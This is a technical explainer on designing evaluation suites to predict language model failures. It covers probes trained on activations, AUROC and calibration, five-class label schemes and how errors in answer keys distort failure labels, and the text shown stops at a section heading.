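# Designing Evaluation Suites for Predicting Language Model Failures: Reliable Labels, Label Noise and Reproducible Records

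## What failure prediction is and how a probe is trained for it

Failure prediction is the task of estimating how likely a language model's response is to be a failure: a wrong answer, a refusal to answer, or a low-confidence answer. A failure predictor may produce this estimate before the model starts writing or after the response is complete. It may use the text of the response, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or the numbers the model computes internally. The usual tool for the internal numbers is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from them.

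The score lets the system act before a wrong answer does harm. The system can decline to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. It improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points across ten models and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The system can also hand the question to a person. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a diagnostic network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. A third option is to choose another model, a problem that *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) places in the older literature on "learning to defer". In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of five model configurations and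 sent every maths problem to the one with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest configuration at 70% lower cost.

A failure predictor learns from labels, which are the outcomes that someone records for responses, such as "correct" or "wrong". Its reported score comes from comparing its predictions with more labels, so a labelling mistake can pass through both training and scoring unnoticed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to count on the model's internals to expose a bad label. Correctness is a relation between the output and the world, so the model need not represent it, whereas refusing is a decision made by the model, and the computation behind it must leave a trace inside the model.

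Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output the probability that they would answer a question correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question as evidence. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the internal activations of an unmodified language model. The network separated true statements from false ones with 71 to 83% accuracy. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the words that carry the answer, and that a probe trained on one skill did not work on another.

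### From a question to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation (many papers say "hidden state"). A toy model with three layers and four numbers per activation would compute 15 activations for a five-token question, and one of them might be (0.2, −1.3, 0.0, 0.7). Even a small open model such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation.

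Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used that model in an experiment simple enough to show the whole pipeline:

1. The evaluator collects questions. Di Cicco took 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.
2. The model writes a response to each one. Only its first attempt counted.
3. A grader, meaning whatever turns a response into a label, checks the response. Here each task came with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones.
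4. The grader's verdict becomes the label. There were 178 passes and 266 failures.
5. The evaluator stores an activation for each question. Di Cicco kept the one at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any output, from each of the top eight layers.
6. The probe learns from the activations and labels of a random 80% of the tasks.
7. The probe scores the remaining 20%, and the evaluator compares those scores with the labels.

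Di Cicco repeated the last two steps over 50 random splits, choosing the layer and the probe's settings using only the training part of each split. The probe's average AUROC on the held-out tasks was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier given only the prompt's length reached 0.657.

A probe must be scored on held-out questions because, with 2,560 adjustable weights and about 355 training tasks, it can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin toss. Its score on the training tasks therefore carries almost no information. Even a good held-out score doesn't show what information the probe is using. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that adding activations to a predictor that already had the prompt, the response and its probabilities raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on one recall task.

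The evaluator also has to choose which token the probe reads. On trivia questions put to one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself. The later reading is better, but it comes too late to save the compute used to generate the answer. For models that reason at length, a probe can instead read the early reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 for a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where no answer has yet appeared.

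### Two recipes for a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and sometimes adds a constant. With weights (−0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −0.1, the two-number activation (1, 3) gets the score −0.6 + 2.4 − 0.1 = 1.7. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. There are two standard ways to find the weights.

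The simpler one takes the difference between two averages. The evaluator averages the activations of all the failures, averages those of all the successes, and subtracts:

w = mean(failures) − mean(successes)

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is a new activation, m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose two failures have the activations (0, 4) and (2, 4), and two successes have (3, 0) and (5, 0). The averages are (1, 4) for failures and (4, 0) for successes, so w is (−3, 4), its length is 5 and m is (2.5, 2). A new activation (1, 3) scores (4.5 + 4) / 5 = 1.7, which is positive and so on the failure side. The activation (4, 2) scores −0.9, which is on the success side. Some papers subtract the failure average from the success average and predict success instead, which changes only the sign.

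The other recipe is regularised logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability of failure,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and searches for the weights w and constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a response with the label "failure" and 0 for one with the label "success". The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to what the labels record. The second is the regularisation: it penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to exploit accidents of a small training set. If the search ended at the weights and constant of the earlier example, the score of 1.7 would become a failure probability of 0.85, and −0.9 would become 0.29. The strength of the penalty, λ, is a matter of trial. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values between 0.001 and 10,000, kept the one that did best on a validation set,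 and touched the test set once.

The mean difference has nothing to tune, but it does not account for how the activations scatter around their averages. Logistic regression accounts for this scatter, so it can also overfit.

### AUROC and calibration

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one failure and one success. The first failure scores higher than all three successes and the second scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

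AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 5/6. It also doesn't account for how rare failures are, which can surprise people when they set an alarm threshold. For example, if 20 of 1,000 responses are failures, a threshold that catches 16 of them and flags 10% of the successes raises 114 alarms, of which 98 are false.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a predictor gives 100 responses a failure probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should be failures. If only 60 are, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error, which Guo and colleagues use as their main measure, sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 60 of those 100 responses are failures, and another 300 responses have a stated probability of 0.1 and include 30 failures. The expected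 calibration error is then (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.05. Platt scaling is a common way to correct poor calibration. It passes the raw score z through 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)) and fits a and b on a validation set. When a is positive, this leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

A predictor can rank questions well and still give poor probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained theirs only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well (0.928), but its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.194. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training lowered the score to 0.042. Good ranking is enough for a system that only sorts responses for human review, but a system that weighs the chance of failure against a price also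 needs accurate probabilities.

### An example: *No Answer Needed*

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how well a single mean-difference probe trained on one kind of question works on another. They used six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given three example questions with answers, then the real question. They stored the activation at the question's last token, let the model answer at temperature 0 (always choosing the most probable next token) and marked the answer against the reference.

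They set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers, though the best layer ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained each probe on other trivia questions and tested it on six sets.

| Test questions | Lowest AUROC of the six models | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
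| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680 | 0.825 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732 | 0.880 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.858 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586 | 0.770 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.601 |

For comparison, the team also trained classifiers on a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the question. The stronger classifier beat the probe on trivia for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898, but scored at or below chance on simple arithmetic. In the four middle rows of the table, the probe beat both the embedding classifiers and the model's own stated confidence in 22 of 24 cases. So the probe probably picks up something about the model, not just whether a question looks like hard trivia.

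The probe needs very few training examples. Its performance was already robust with 160 questions, and training on 2,560 matched training on the full 48,540. One person can check 160 labels by hand in a day or two, so for a probe like this, checking labels may well be a better use of effort than collecting more.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Mistakes in mathematics can leave a trace, since Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on maths problems and got an AUROC of 0.84 for one small maths model. At least part of the trouble is therefore that a direction learned from trivia does not transfer to maths. The labels may also be part of it. The first study's six models got only 10.7 to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems right, and the best of them was DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, which the team ran without any reasoning-specific prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues took a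 majority vote over five attempts, and a pool of models that included the 7-billion-parameter version scored 85 to 95% on the same benchmark. Many of the answers labelled wrong in the first study may therefore be ones the model gave without working through the problem.

Reasoning makes failures harder to predict for a probe that reads only the prompt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought the AUROC back up to 0.76.

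### Where a label can go wrong

A label can be wrong for three reasons. The answer key, which lists the reference answers, may contain errors. The grader may score a response incorrectly, as when a string comparison rejects a correct answer because of an unexpected spelling. The definition of the outcome may also put a response in an unsuitable class, even when the key and the grader are correct.

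In *No Answer Needed*, some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted those replies as incorrect, whereas Orgad and colleagues left out every case in which the model refused to answer. The choice matters because the "I don't know" questions were at the far end of the probe's scale in *No Answer Needed*, beyond most of the ordinary wrong answers, so some of the probe's apparent skill at predicting errors may be skill at predicting when a model will decline to answer.

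## Defining the outcomes to be predicted

Before collecting any responses, the evaluator should write a label scheme that lists the outcomes a response can have and gives a rule for assigning each one. The rules should cover every doubtful case, such as a reply of "I don't know". Writing the scheme first keeps the evaluator from settling these cases in whichever way makes the probe look best.

The choice of definition can change many labels. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared two definitions of a hallucination, the usual word for a fluent but false statement by a language model. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference answer does not support. Under the second, it has to contradict the reference or include a specific false detail. If the reference is "Paris", the answer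 "Paris, on the Seine" is a hallucination only under the first definition. The same judge model (a language model used as a grader) labeled the same 900 answers under both definitions. With short prompts, switching the definition changed 29.6% of the labels. Expanding the prompt for the second definition into a step-by-step decision tree changed only 4.3%.

### What the response did

A workable scheme puts every response into exactly one of five classes: correct, wrong, refused, abstained or unusable. A refusal declines a request as one the model should not fulfil, while an abstention declines to answer on the grounds that the model does not know or the question cannot be answered. Many published schemes merge the two. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the question set SimpleQA with three grades: correct, incorrect and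 not attempted. Labelling refusals and abstentions separately takes little extra work, and anyone can merge them later, whereas splitting a merged class means reading the responses again.

Unusable responses contain no answer to mark, usually because they were cut off at the length limit or are garbled. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, reported unparseable replies separately and left them out of the scores. There were so few that counting them as wrong would have lowered one model's accuracy only from 82.2% to 81.0%. Cut-off answers can be far more common. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, 258 of the 900 answers hit the length limit, and the annotators labelled them as they stood. The three judge models that agreed best with the main human annotator disagreed with that person on 20 to 23% of the cut-off answers, but on only 4 to 5% of answers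 of up to 32 tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from length, since the same judges disagreed on 18 to 19% of complete long answers. It is still worth recording which answers hit the limit.

A grader failure is separate from the outcome of the response being graded. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) labels a response "not attempted" whenever the judge model fails to return a valid grade. A probe trained on these labels would learn partly from the judge's failures, as if they were the model's behaviour.

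### Confidence as a separate scale

The evaluator should record confidence as a number beside the class, however they measure it, rather than add "low confidence" as a sixth class. With a sixth class, the reply "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure" would belong both there and under "correct". Confidence also doesn't always match correctness in practice. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated how confident a reader would take each response to be. They picked out one group of responses that were all wrong, with an average perceived confidence of 0.81, and another that were all correct, with an average of 0.45.

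A wrong answer therefore still counts as wrong when the model hedges. The grading prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* has the same rule. Epstein uses "confident error" for any wrong answer where the model doesn't decline to answer, regardless of how sure the model was. That name can mislead, so "wrong" is safer.

Some applications treat a low-confidence answer as a failure. For these, the evaluator can set a confidence threshold and train a second predictor to predict which responses fall below it. Each response then has separate labels for correctness and confidence, so an answer labeled correct can still be labeled a failure for low confidence.

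### One response or one question

A label can describe a single response or a given model's performance on a question. A question-level label summarizes several attempts, for example as a success rate (the share of attempts the model gets right) or as the majority vote that Lugoloobi and colleagues used.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 sampled attempts. Labelling each response gives six successes and four failures, while labelling the question by majority vote gives a single success. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt receives the same activation all ten times, so it gives all ten responses the same score. Its best possible prediction is a failure probability of 0.4. If every question in a suite had this success rate, the probe's AUROC on the response-level labels would be 0.5, even if it predicted the success rate perfectly. The probe's score can support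 a claim about how likely this model is to fail this question under these settings, but not a claim that a particular response is wrong.

A probe that reads the finished response can support the stronger claim only if the test compares responses to the same question. When the evaluator pools responses across questions, a probe that only detects hard questions can still get a high AUROC.

In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) labelled every response separately. For each question, they used one greedy response (temperature 0) and eight or ten responses sampled at temperature 1. For Llama-7B, adding the sampled responses to the training data raised a linear probe's average AUROC on sampled responses from 0.758 to 0.888, but lowered it on greedy responses from 0.777 to 0.753. It therefore seems best to train a probe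 on the kind of response it will score.

Their data also show how much a question-level label depends on the sampling settings. On the same trivia test questions, 42.7% of Llama-7B's greedy responses counted as hallucinations, compared with 76.9% of the sampled ones. A label marking a question as one the model fails is therefore incomplete without the settings.

### From five classes to two

The probes described so far separate two classes, so the evaluator has to reduce the five outcomes to two. Suppose the evaluator asks an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) each of the 2,000 questions in a suite once, at temperature 0. The model answers 1,400 correctly and 400 incorrectly, declines 160 by refusing or abstaining, and produces unusable outputs for the other 40. Its failure rate depends on how the evaluator assigns the five outcomes to the two classes.

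| What counts as failure, and against what | Failures | Successes | Left out | Failure rate | AUROC of a probe that detects only declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, against correct | 400 | 1,400 | 200 | 22.2% | 0.50 |
| Wrong or declined, against correct | 560 | 1,400 | 40 | 28.6% | 0.64 |
| Everything that is not correct | 600 | 1,400 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.63 |
| Wrong, against correct or declined | 400 | 1,560 | 40 | 20.4% | 0.45 |

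The last column shows results for a hypothetical probe that gives the 160 declined questions its highest failure scores and scores all the others at random, so its scores carry no information about which answers are wrong. When declines count as failures, it still gets 0.64, because it ranks 160 of the 560 failures perfectly and the other 400 at chance: (160 × 1 + 400 × 0.5) / 560. When declines count as successes, it does worse than chance.

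The mapping also changes what a probe learns in training. Let W, D and C be the average activations for wrong, declined and correct responses. The mean-difference recipe then gives these directions:

- wrong against correct: w = W − C
- wrong or declined against correct: w = 0.71W + 0.29D − C
- wrong against correct or declined: w = W − (0.90C + 0.10D)

Declined responses shift the probe towards or away from themselves, depending on which label the evaluator gives them, and have no effect if the evaluator leaves them out. The "I don't know" questions in *No Answer Needed* suggest that the shift towards them could be strong.

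Each of these mappings is defensible. Leaving out declines, as Orgad and colleagues did, isolates factual error. It corresponds to the measure that *HalluLens* (2025) describes as "correct given attempted", which would be 1,400 / 1,800, or 77.8%, in the hypothetical suite. But the resulting prediction only estimates how likely the model is to be wrong if it attempts an answer. A probe that reads only the prompt has to score every question, including the kinds missing from its training data, before anyone knows whether the model will attempt an answer.

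Counting a decline as a failure makes sense when the user needs an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) has both the judge model and the human annotators mark responses as correct, incorrect or refused, then counts refusals as errors. Suresh and colleagues also put refusals and hallucinations under one label, because they wanted to find a factually correct response whenever one existed. Part of their system tries another response after the probe flags the first, which is also reasonable when the first is "I don't know". They checked whether refusals dominated the failure class and found a common refusal phrase in at most 1.4% of the greedy test responses on their two sets of factual questions, so combining the labels probably made little difference there. It would make a large difference in the hypothetical suite, where 160 of the 560 failures are declines.

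Merging abstentions and hallucinations into one failure category also hides differences between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses in line with the facts 38.8% of the time, so both have a failure rate of 61.2% if every other response counts as a failure. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained much more often.

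The detector *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite mapping, grouping abstentions with correct responses. The team gave a judge model, GPT-4o, the question, any supporting context, a list of acceptable answers, any known wrong answers, and the response. The judge labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the team then combined correct responses and abstentions into one class, with hallucinations as the other. They argue that a judge with only two options would more easily mistake an admission of uncertainty for a factual error. They dropped samples where they could not read the judge's output, and they divided the data by question before generating responses, so that no question appeared in both training and test data.

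This suits a detector meant only to flag false claims, since "I don't know" contains none. But a model that never answered anything would also get a perfect record. This matters in practice because models can decline often, as GPT-oss-20B did on 55.93% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. CHORD also defines abstention only as refusal for lack of knowledge, so a refusal on safety grounds has no obvious class.

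The evaluator should choose the mapping based on what the system will do with a flagged response. Wrong answers and declines can share a class if the system sends difficult questions to a stronger model, since both need that treatment, but not if it raises an alarm about answers that a user might believe. Epstein separates them because a system can pass a decline to a person, whereas nothing marks a wrong answer as needing one. In either case, the evaluator should store all five classes and merge them in code, so that someone with a different purpose can choose another mapping without relabelling.

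### A specimen label definition

The hypothetical suite could use the following one-page definition.

1. Label one response at a time. Read the question, the answer key and the whole response, but no probe scores.
2. If the response states an answer, label it "correct" when the answer matches the key and the response contains no specific false detail. Otherwise label it "wrong".
3. If it states no answer, label it "refused" when the model treats the request as one it should not fulfil, and "abstained" when the model says that it does not know or that the question has no answer.
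4. Label it "unusable" if the length limit cut it off before an answer, or if the output is empty or garbled. Any other complete reply without an answer is "wrong".
5. If the key says that the question has no answer, a reply that says so is "correct" and a definite answer is "wrong".
6. Record confidence in its own column. It never changes the class.
7. If the grader or the connection fails, assign no label. Repeat the step, and pass the case to a person if it fails again.
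8. If a case fits no rule, add a dated rule and recheck the earlier labels that it affects.

The borderline examples below all respond to the question "In which year did Marie Curie receive her second Nobel Prize?" The key is 1911.

| Response | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1911, for chemistry" | Correct | The extra detail is true |
| "1911, shared with Pierre Curie" | Wrong | The extra detail is false |
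| "Probably 1911, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Hedging affects only the confidence column |
| "I'm not certain, but I think 1903" | Wrong | Hedging does not excuse an error |
| "1903 or 1911" | Wrong | The response does not choose |
| "1903. No, that was her first. 1911" | Correct | The response withdraws the earlier answer |
| "In the 1910s" | Wrong | The question asks for a year |
| "I can't look this up, but it was 1911" | Correct | The response still gives an answer |
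| "I can't discuss private individuals" | Refused | The model treats the request as improper |
| "She received her second prize in" (cut off) | Unusable | The answer is missing |
| "It was 1911, when the Academy" (cut off) | Correct, flagged as cut off | The answer came before the cut |

Another evaluator could reasonably settle some of these cases differently. Under the grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a reply too vague to make a factual claim is classed as a refusal, but an incomplete answer is classed as an error. Valjakka and colleagues count a vague answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. In Epstein's scheme a decline is never correct, so a model that gave the right treatment length but also declined got no credit. Under the specimen's rules that reply would be correct.

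## Choosing tasks and checking their answer keys

The specimen definition compares each response with an answer key, so a wrong key produces a wrong label even when the grader follows every rule. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has Marin and a neighbour each eating 4 apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150, so a model that answers 240 gets the label "wrong". Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced the mistake to a reference solution that in effect has the neighbour eating one apple a day.

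### What a task needs

A task needs exactly one defensible answer. In another GSM8K problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. Three paid hours come to $75 if the later hours cost $30 each, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. The key gives $75, but Land and Bikel report that most models answered $105. An easy way to test for this kind of ambiguity is to have two people solve the question separately, without the key.

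Numerical answers also need a stated tolerance. The original grading prompt for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, required a number to match the key to its last significant figure. When the key for a question about United Nations volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, an answer of 8,333 counted as wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, includes an acceptable range in each numerical key. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, medium-sized quantities up to about 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. The key for the volunteer question now allows any answer from 8,199 to 8,365. Date keys also need to be precise enough for the question, since a key that gives only a year can't be used to check the answer to a question about the exact day.

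The correct answer to a question should not change with time. The answer to the volunteer question stays the same because the question specifies "in 2019", but a paper's citation count will eventually exceed any range in the answer key.

Finally, the model has to produce enough failures to study. In the hypothetical suite, the model attempts 1,800 questions and gets 400 wrong, so a 20% test set holds about 80 wrong answers. A stronger model that got 45 wrong would leave only nine, too few to measure a probe's performance precisely. If the model fails almost every question, there are too few correct answers instead. A pilot run on 100 or 200 questions is usually enough to show whether a task set has either problem.

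### Generated tasks, factual questions and tests

A program can generate tasks and compute their answers. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn existing maths problems into a question template with blanks, a generator that picks valid values for them, and a program that computes the answer. For "Alice has n apples and gives k to Bob", the generator picks k smaller than n and the program returns n − k. The program must also reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Experts checked 209 new variants of competition problems and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. New variants also reduce the chance that a model has memorised the answer.

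The results were worse when Cheng and colleagues made problems harder by changing the computation itself. They then had no known answer to check the program against, and only 75.4% of 2,299 candidates passed the first expert audit. Some templates could be read in two ways, although the code computed only one answer. After repairs, 95.1% were usable.

A bug in a program that computes answer keys can make many of them wrong in the same way. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the program behind a set of tax questions left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero on one line of the form. In one case it computed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 keys. Comparing a few outputs with hand calculations may not expose such bugs. Xiao and Cai found another tax program that counted one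 dependant twice and left out the taxpayer, but still gave the right total exemption because the two errors cancelled out. Someone should therefore read the program's code as well as check its answers.

Curated factual questions cover more topics, but their answer keys are only as reliable as their sources. Short questions about names, dates and places are the easiest to check. Questions about a passage of text are riskier because the key often omits acceptable answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They counted 209 of 750 reading-comprehension questions as badly written or having a wrong key, compared with 9 of 600 questions in three sets of program-generated logic puzzles.

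Programming tasks use tests instead of a written key. The tests should accept any solution that behaves correctly, but test authors often write them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Tests can also be too lenient. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

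Generated tasks whose answers come from an audited program are the safest starting point for labels. But they cover a narrow range of questions, and *No Answer Needed* found that a probe direction learned on one kind of question can transfer poorly to another. A suite meant to support broader claims also needs factual questions, which take longer to check.

### How a few wrong keys produce many false failures

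Let ε be the fraction of questions with a wrong key, and e the fraction of the model's answers that are truly wrong. Suppose that wrong keys are equally common among questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, that a wrong key rejects every correct answer, and that truly wrong answers stay marked wrong. The recorded failures then consist of the truly wrong answers, a fraction e of the total, and the correct answers that met a wrong key, a fraction ε(1 − e). The false-failure share, α, is the fraction of recorded failures that were in truth correct:

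α = ε(1 − e) / (ε(1 − e) + e)

The table applies this to the hypothetical model and to a stronger one, with 1,800 attempted questions and wrong keys for 3% of them.

| | Hypothetical model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly wrong answers | 400 | 45 |
| Correct answers | 1,400 | 1,755 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 42 | about 53 |
| Recorded failures | 442 | about 98 |
| False-failure share (α) | 9.5% | 54% |

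The answer keys have the same error rate, ε, in both columns. A better model makes fewer real errors, but the number of false failures stays about the same, so a larger share of its recorded failures are false. When the model's error rate equals ε, about half of its recorded failures are false. Cutting ε from 3% to 0.5% would reduce the stronger model's share of false failures from 54% to 16%.

The assumption that wrong answers are marked wrong is usually reasonable for open questions, where a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong key, but it is weaker for multiple choice. About 12 of the hypothetical model's 400 wrong answers are to questions with a wrong key. If each question had four options and the model's errors were random, about 4 of those 12 answers would match the key and count as successes. These add to the missed-failure share, β, which is the fraction of recorded successes that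 were actually failures.

### What experts found when they reviewed failures

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers by the model GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had rejected. On 300 questions from three benchmarks built on published exercises and exams, the graders had rejected 152 answers. The reviewers attributed 91 of these rejections to grader error, 57 to a defective question or answer key, and only 4 to clear errors by the model. One defective question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave neither a distance nor a speed.

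Of the 152 recorded failures, 148 were not clear model errors, but that doesn't make the false-failure share 97%. Reviewers blamed the benchmark whenever the question or key was defective, regardless of the model's answer, and some of those questions have no correct answer. The 91 grader errors alone make the share 60% or more. Across these three benchmarks and a fourth, two reviewers disagreed about 56 of the 196 cases that both had seen. In 22 of the 56, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error at all.

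OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had a similar design. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, in 26 they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems. The flaws remained even though OpenAI had already screened the tasks in 2024, when it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

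Both audits looked only at questions that a model had failed, so 97% and 59.4% are not rates for a whole benchmark. The counts give minimum rates, which assume that nothing was wrong with the unreviewed questions, of 19% for the physics sets (57 of 300) and 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified (82 of 500). Reviews that don't depend on the model's answer give better estimates. Ansari and colleagues reviewed two sets of research-level physics questions in this way and found defects in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56. OpenAI screened all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its earlier advice to use that benchmark. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

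Easier benchmarks have the same problem. Vendrow and colleagues call a benchmark "platinum" when careful cleaning has made a score of 100% attainable. They gave each question to several strong models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong keys and removed bad questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, the average number of recorded errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so bad items had caused 77% of the original errors. On GSM8K the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so bad items had caused 48%.

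The ε in the formula should be the fraction of questions where a good answer is marked wrong, not the fraction with any flaw. Vendrow and colleagues list 27 of the 300 sampled GSM8K questions as flawed, which is 9% (their text gives 5%). The average model was marked wrong on only about five of these, because models often read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the key. For GSM8K, ε is therefore about 1.6%.

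Wrong keys can also make a model look overconfident. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the questions where they had changed the wording or the key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. Much of its apparent overconfidence on these questions seems to have been confidence in correct answers that didn't match the old keys. However, the team used models' answers as supporting evidence when checking and repairing questions, so some of the accuracy gain could come from new keys that repeat a mistake the models share.

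### Cleaning a question set in stages

Haas and colleagues describe every stage of reducing SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified. The last column gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions it answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly.

| Stage | Questions left | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
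| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with very similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
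| Resolve conflicting sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Write acceptable ranges into numerical keys | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The early stages deal with repetition and balance. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Near-duplicates like these are a particular problem for a probe because they can appear in both its training and test sets.

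Only the three stages after balancing improve the keys. Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the answers of several models that could search the web. For non-numerical questions, they corrected what they could and removed those that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer. They removed numerical questions unless every source agreed with the key to within 5%. These two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. Together with the new ranges, they raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4.

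The last stage then dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which erased most of the gain. Anyone comparing only the first and last scores, 55.1 and 55.6, would conclude that the cleaning made almost no difference.

### Why choosing hard questions also chooses bad keys

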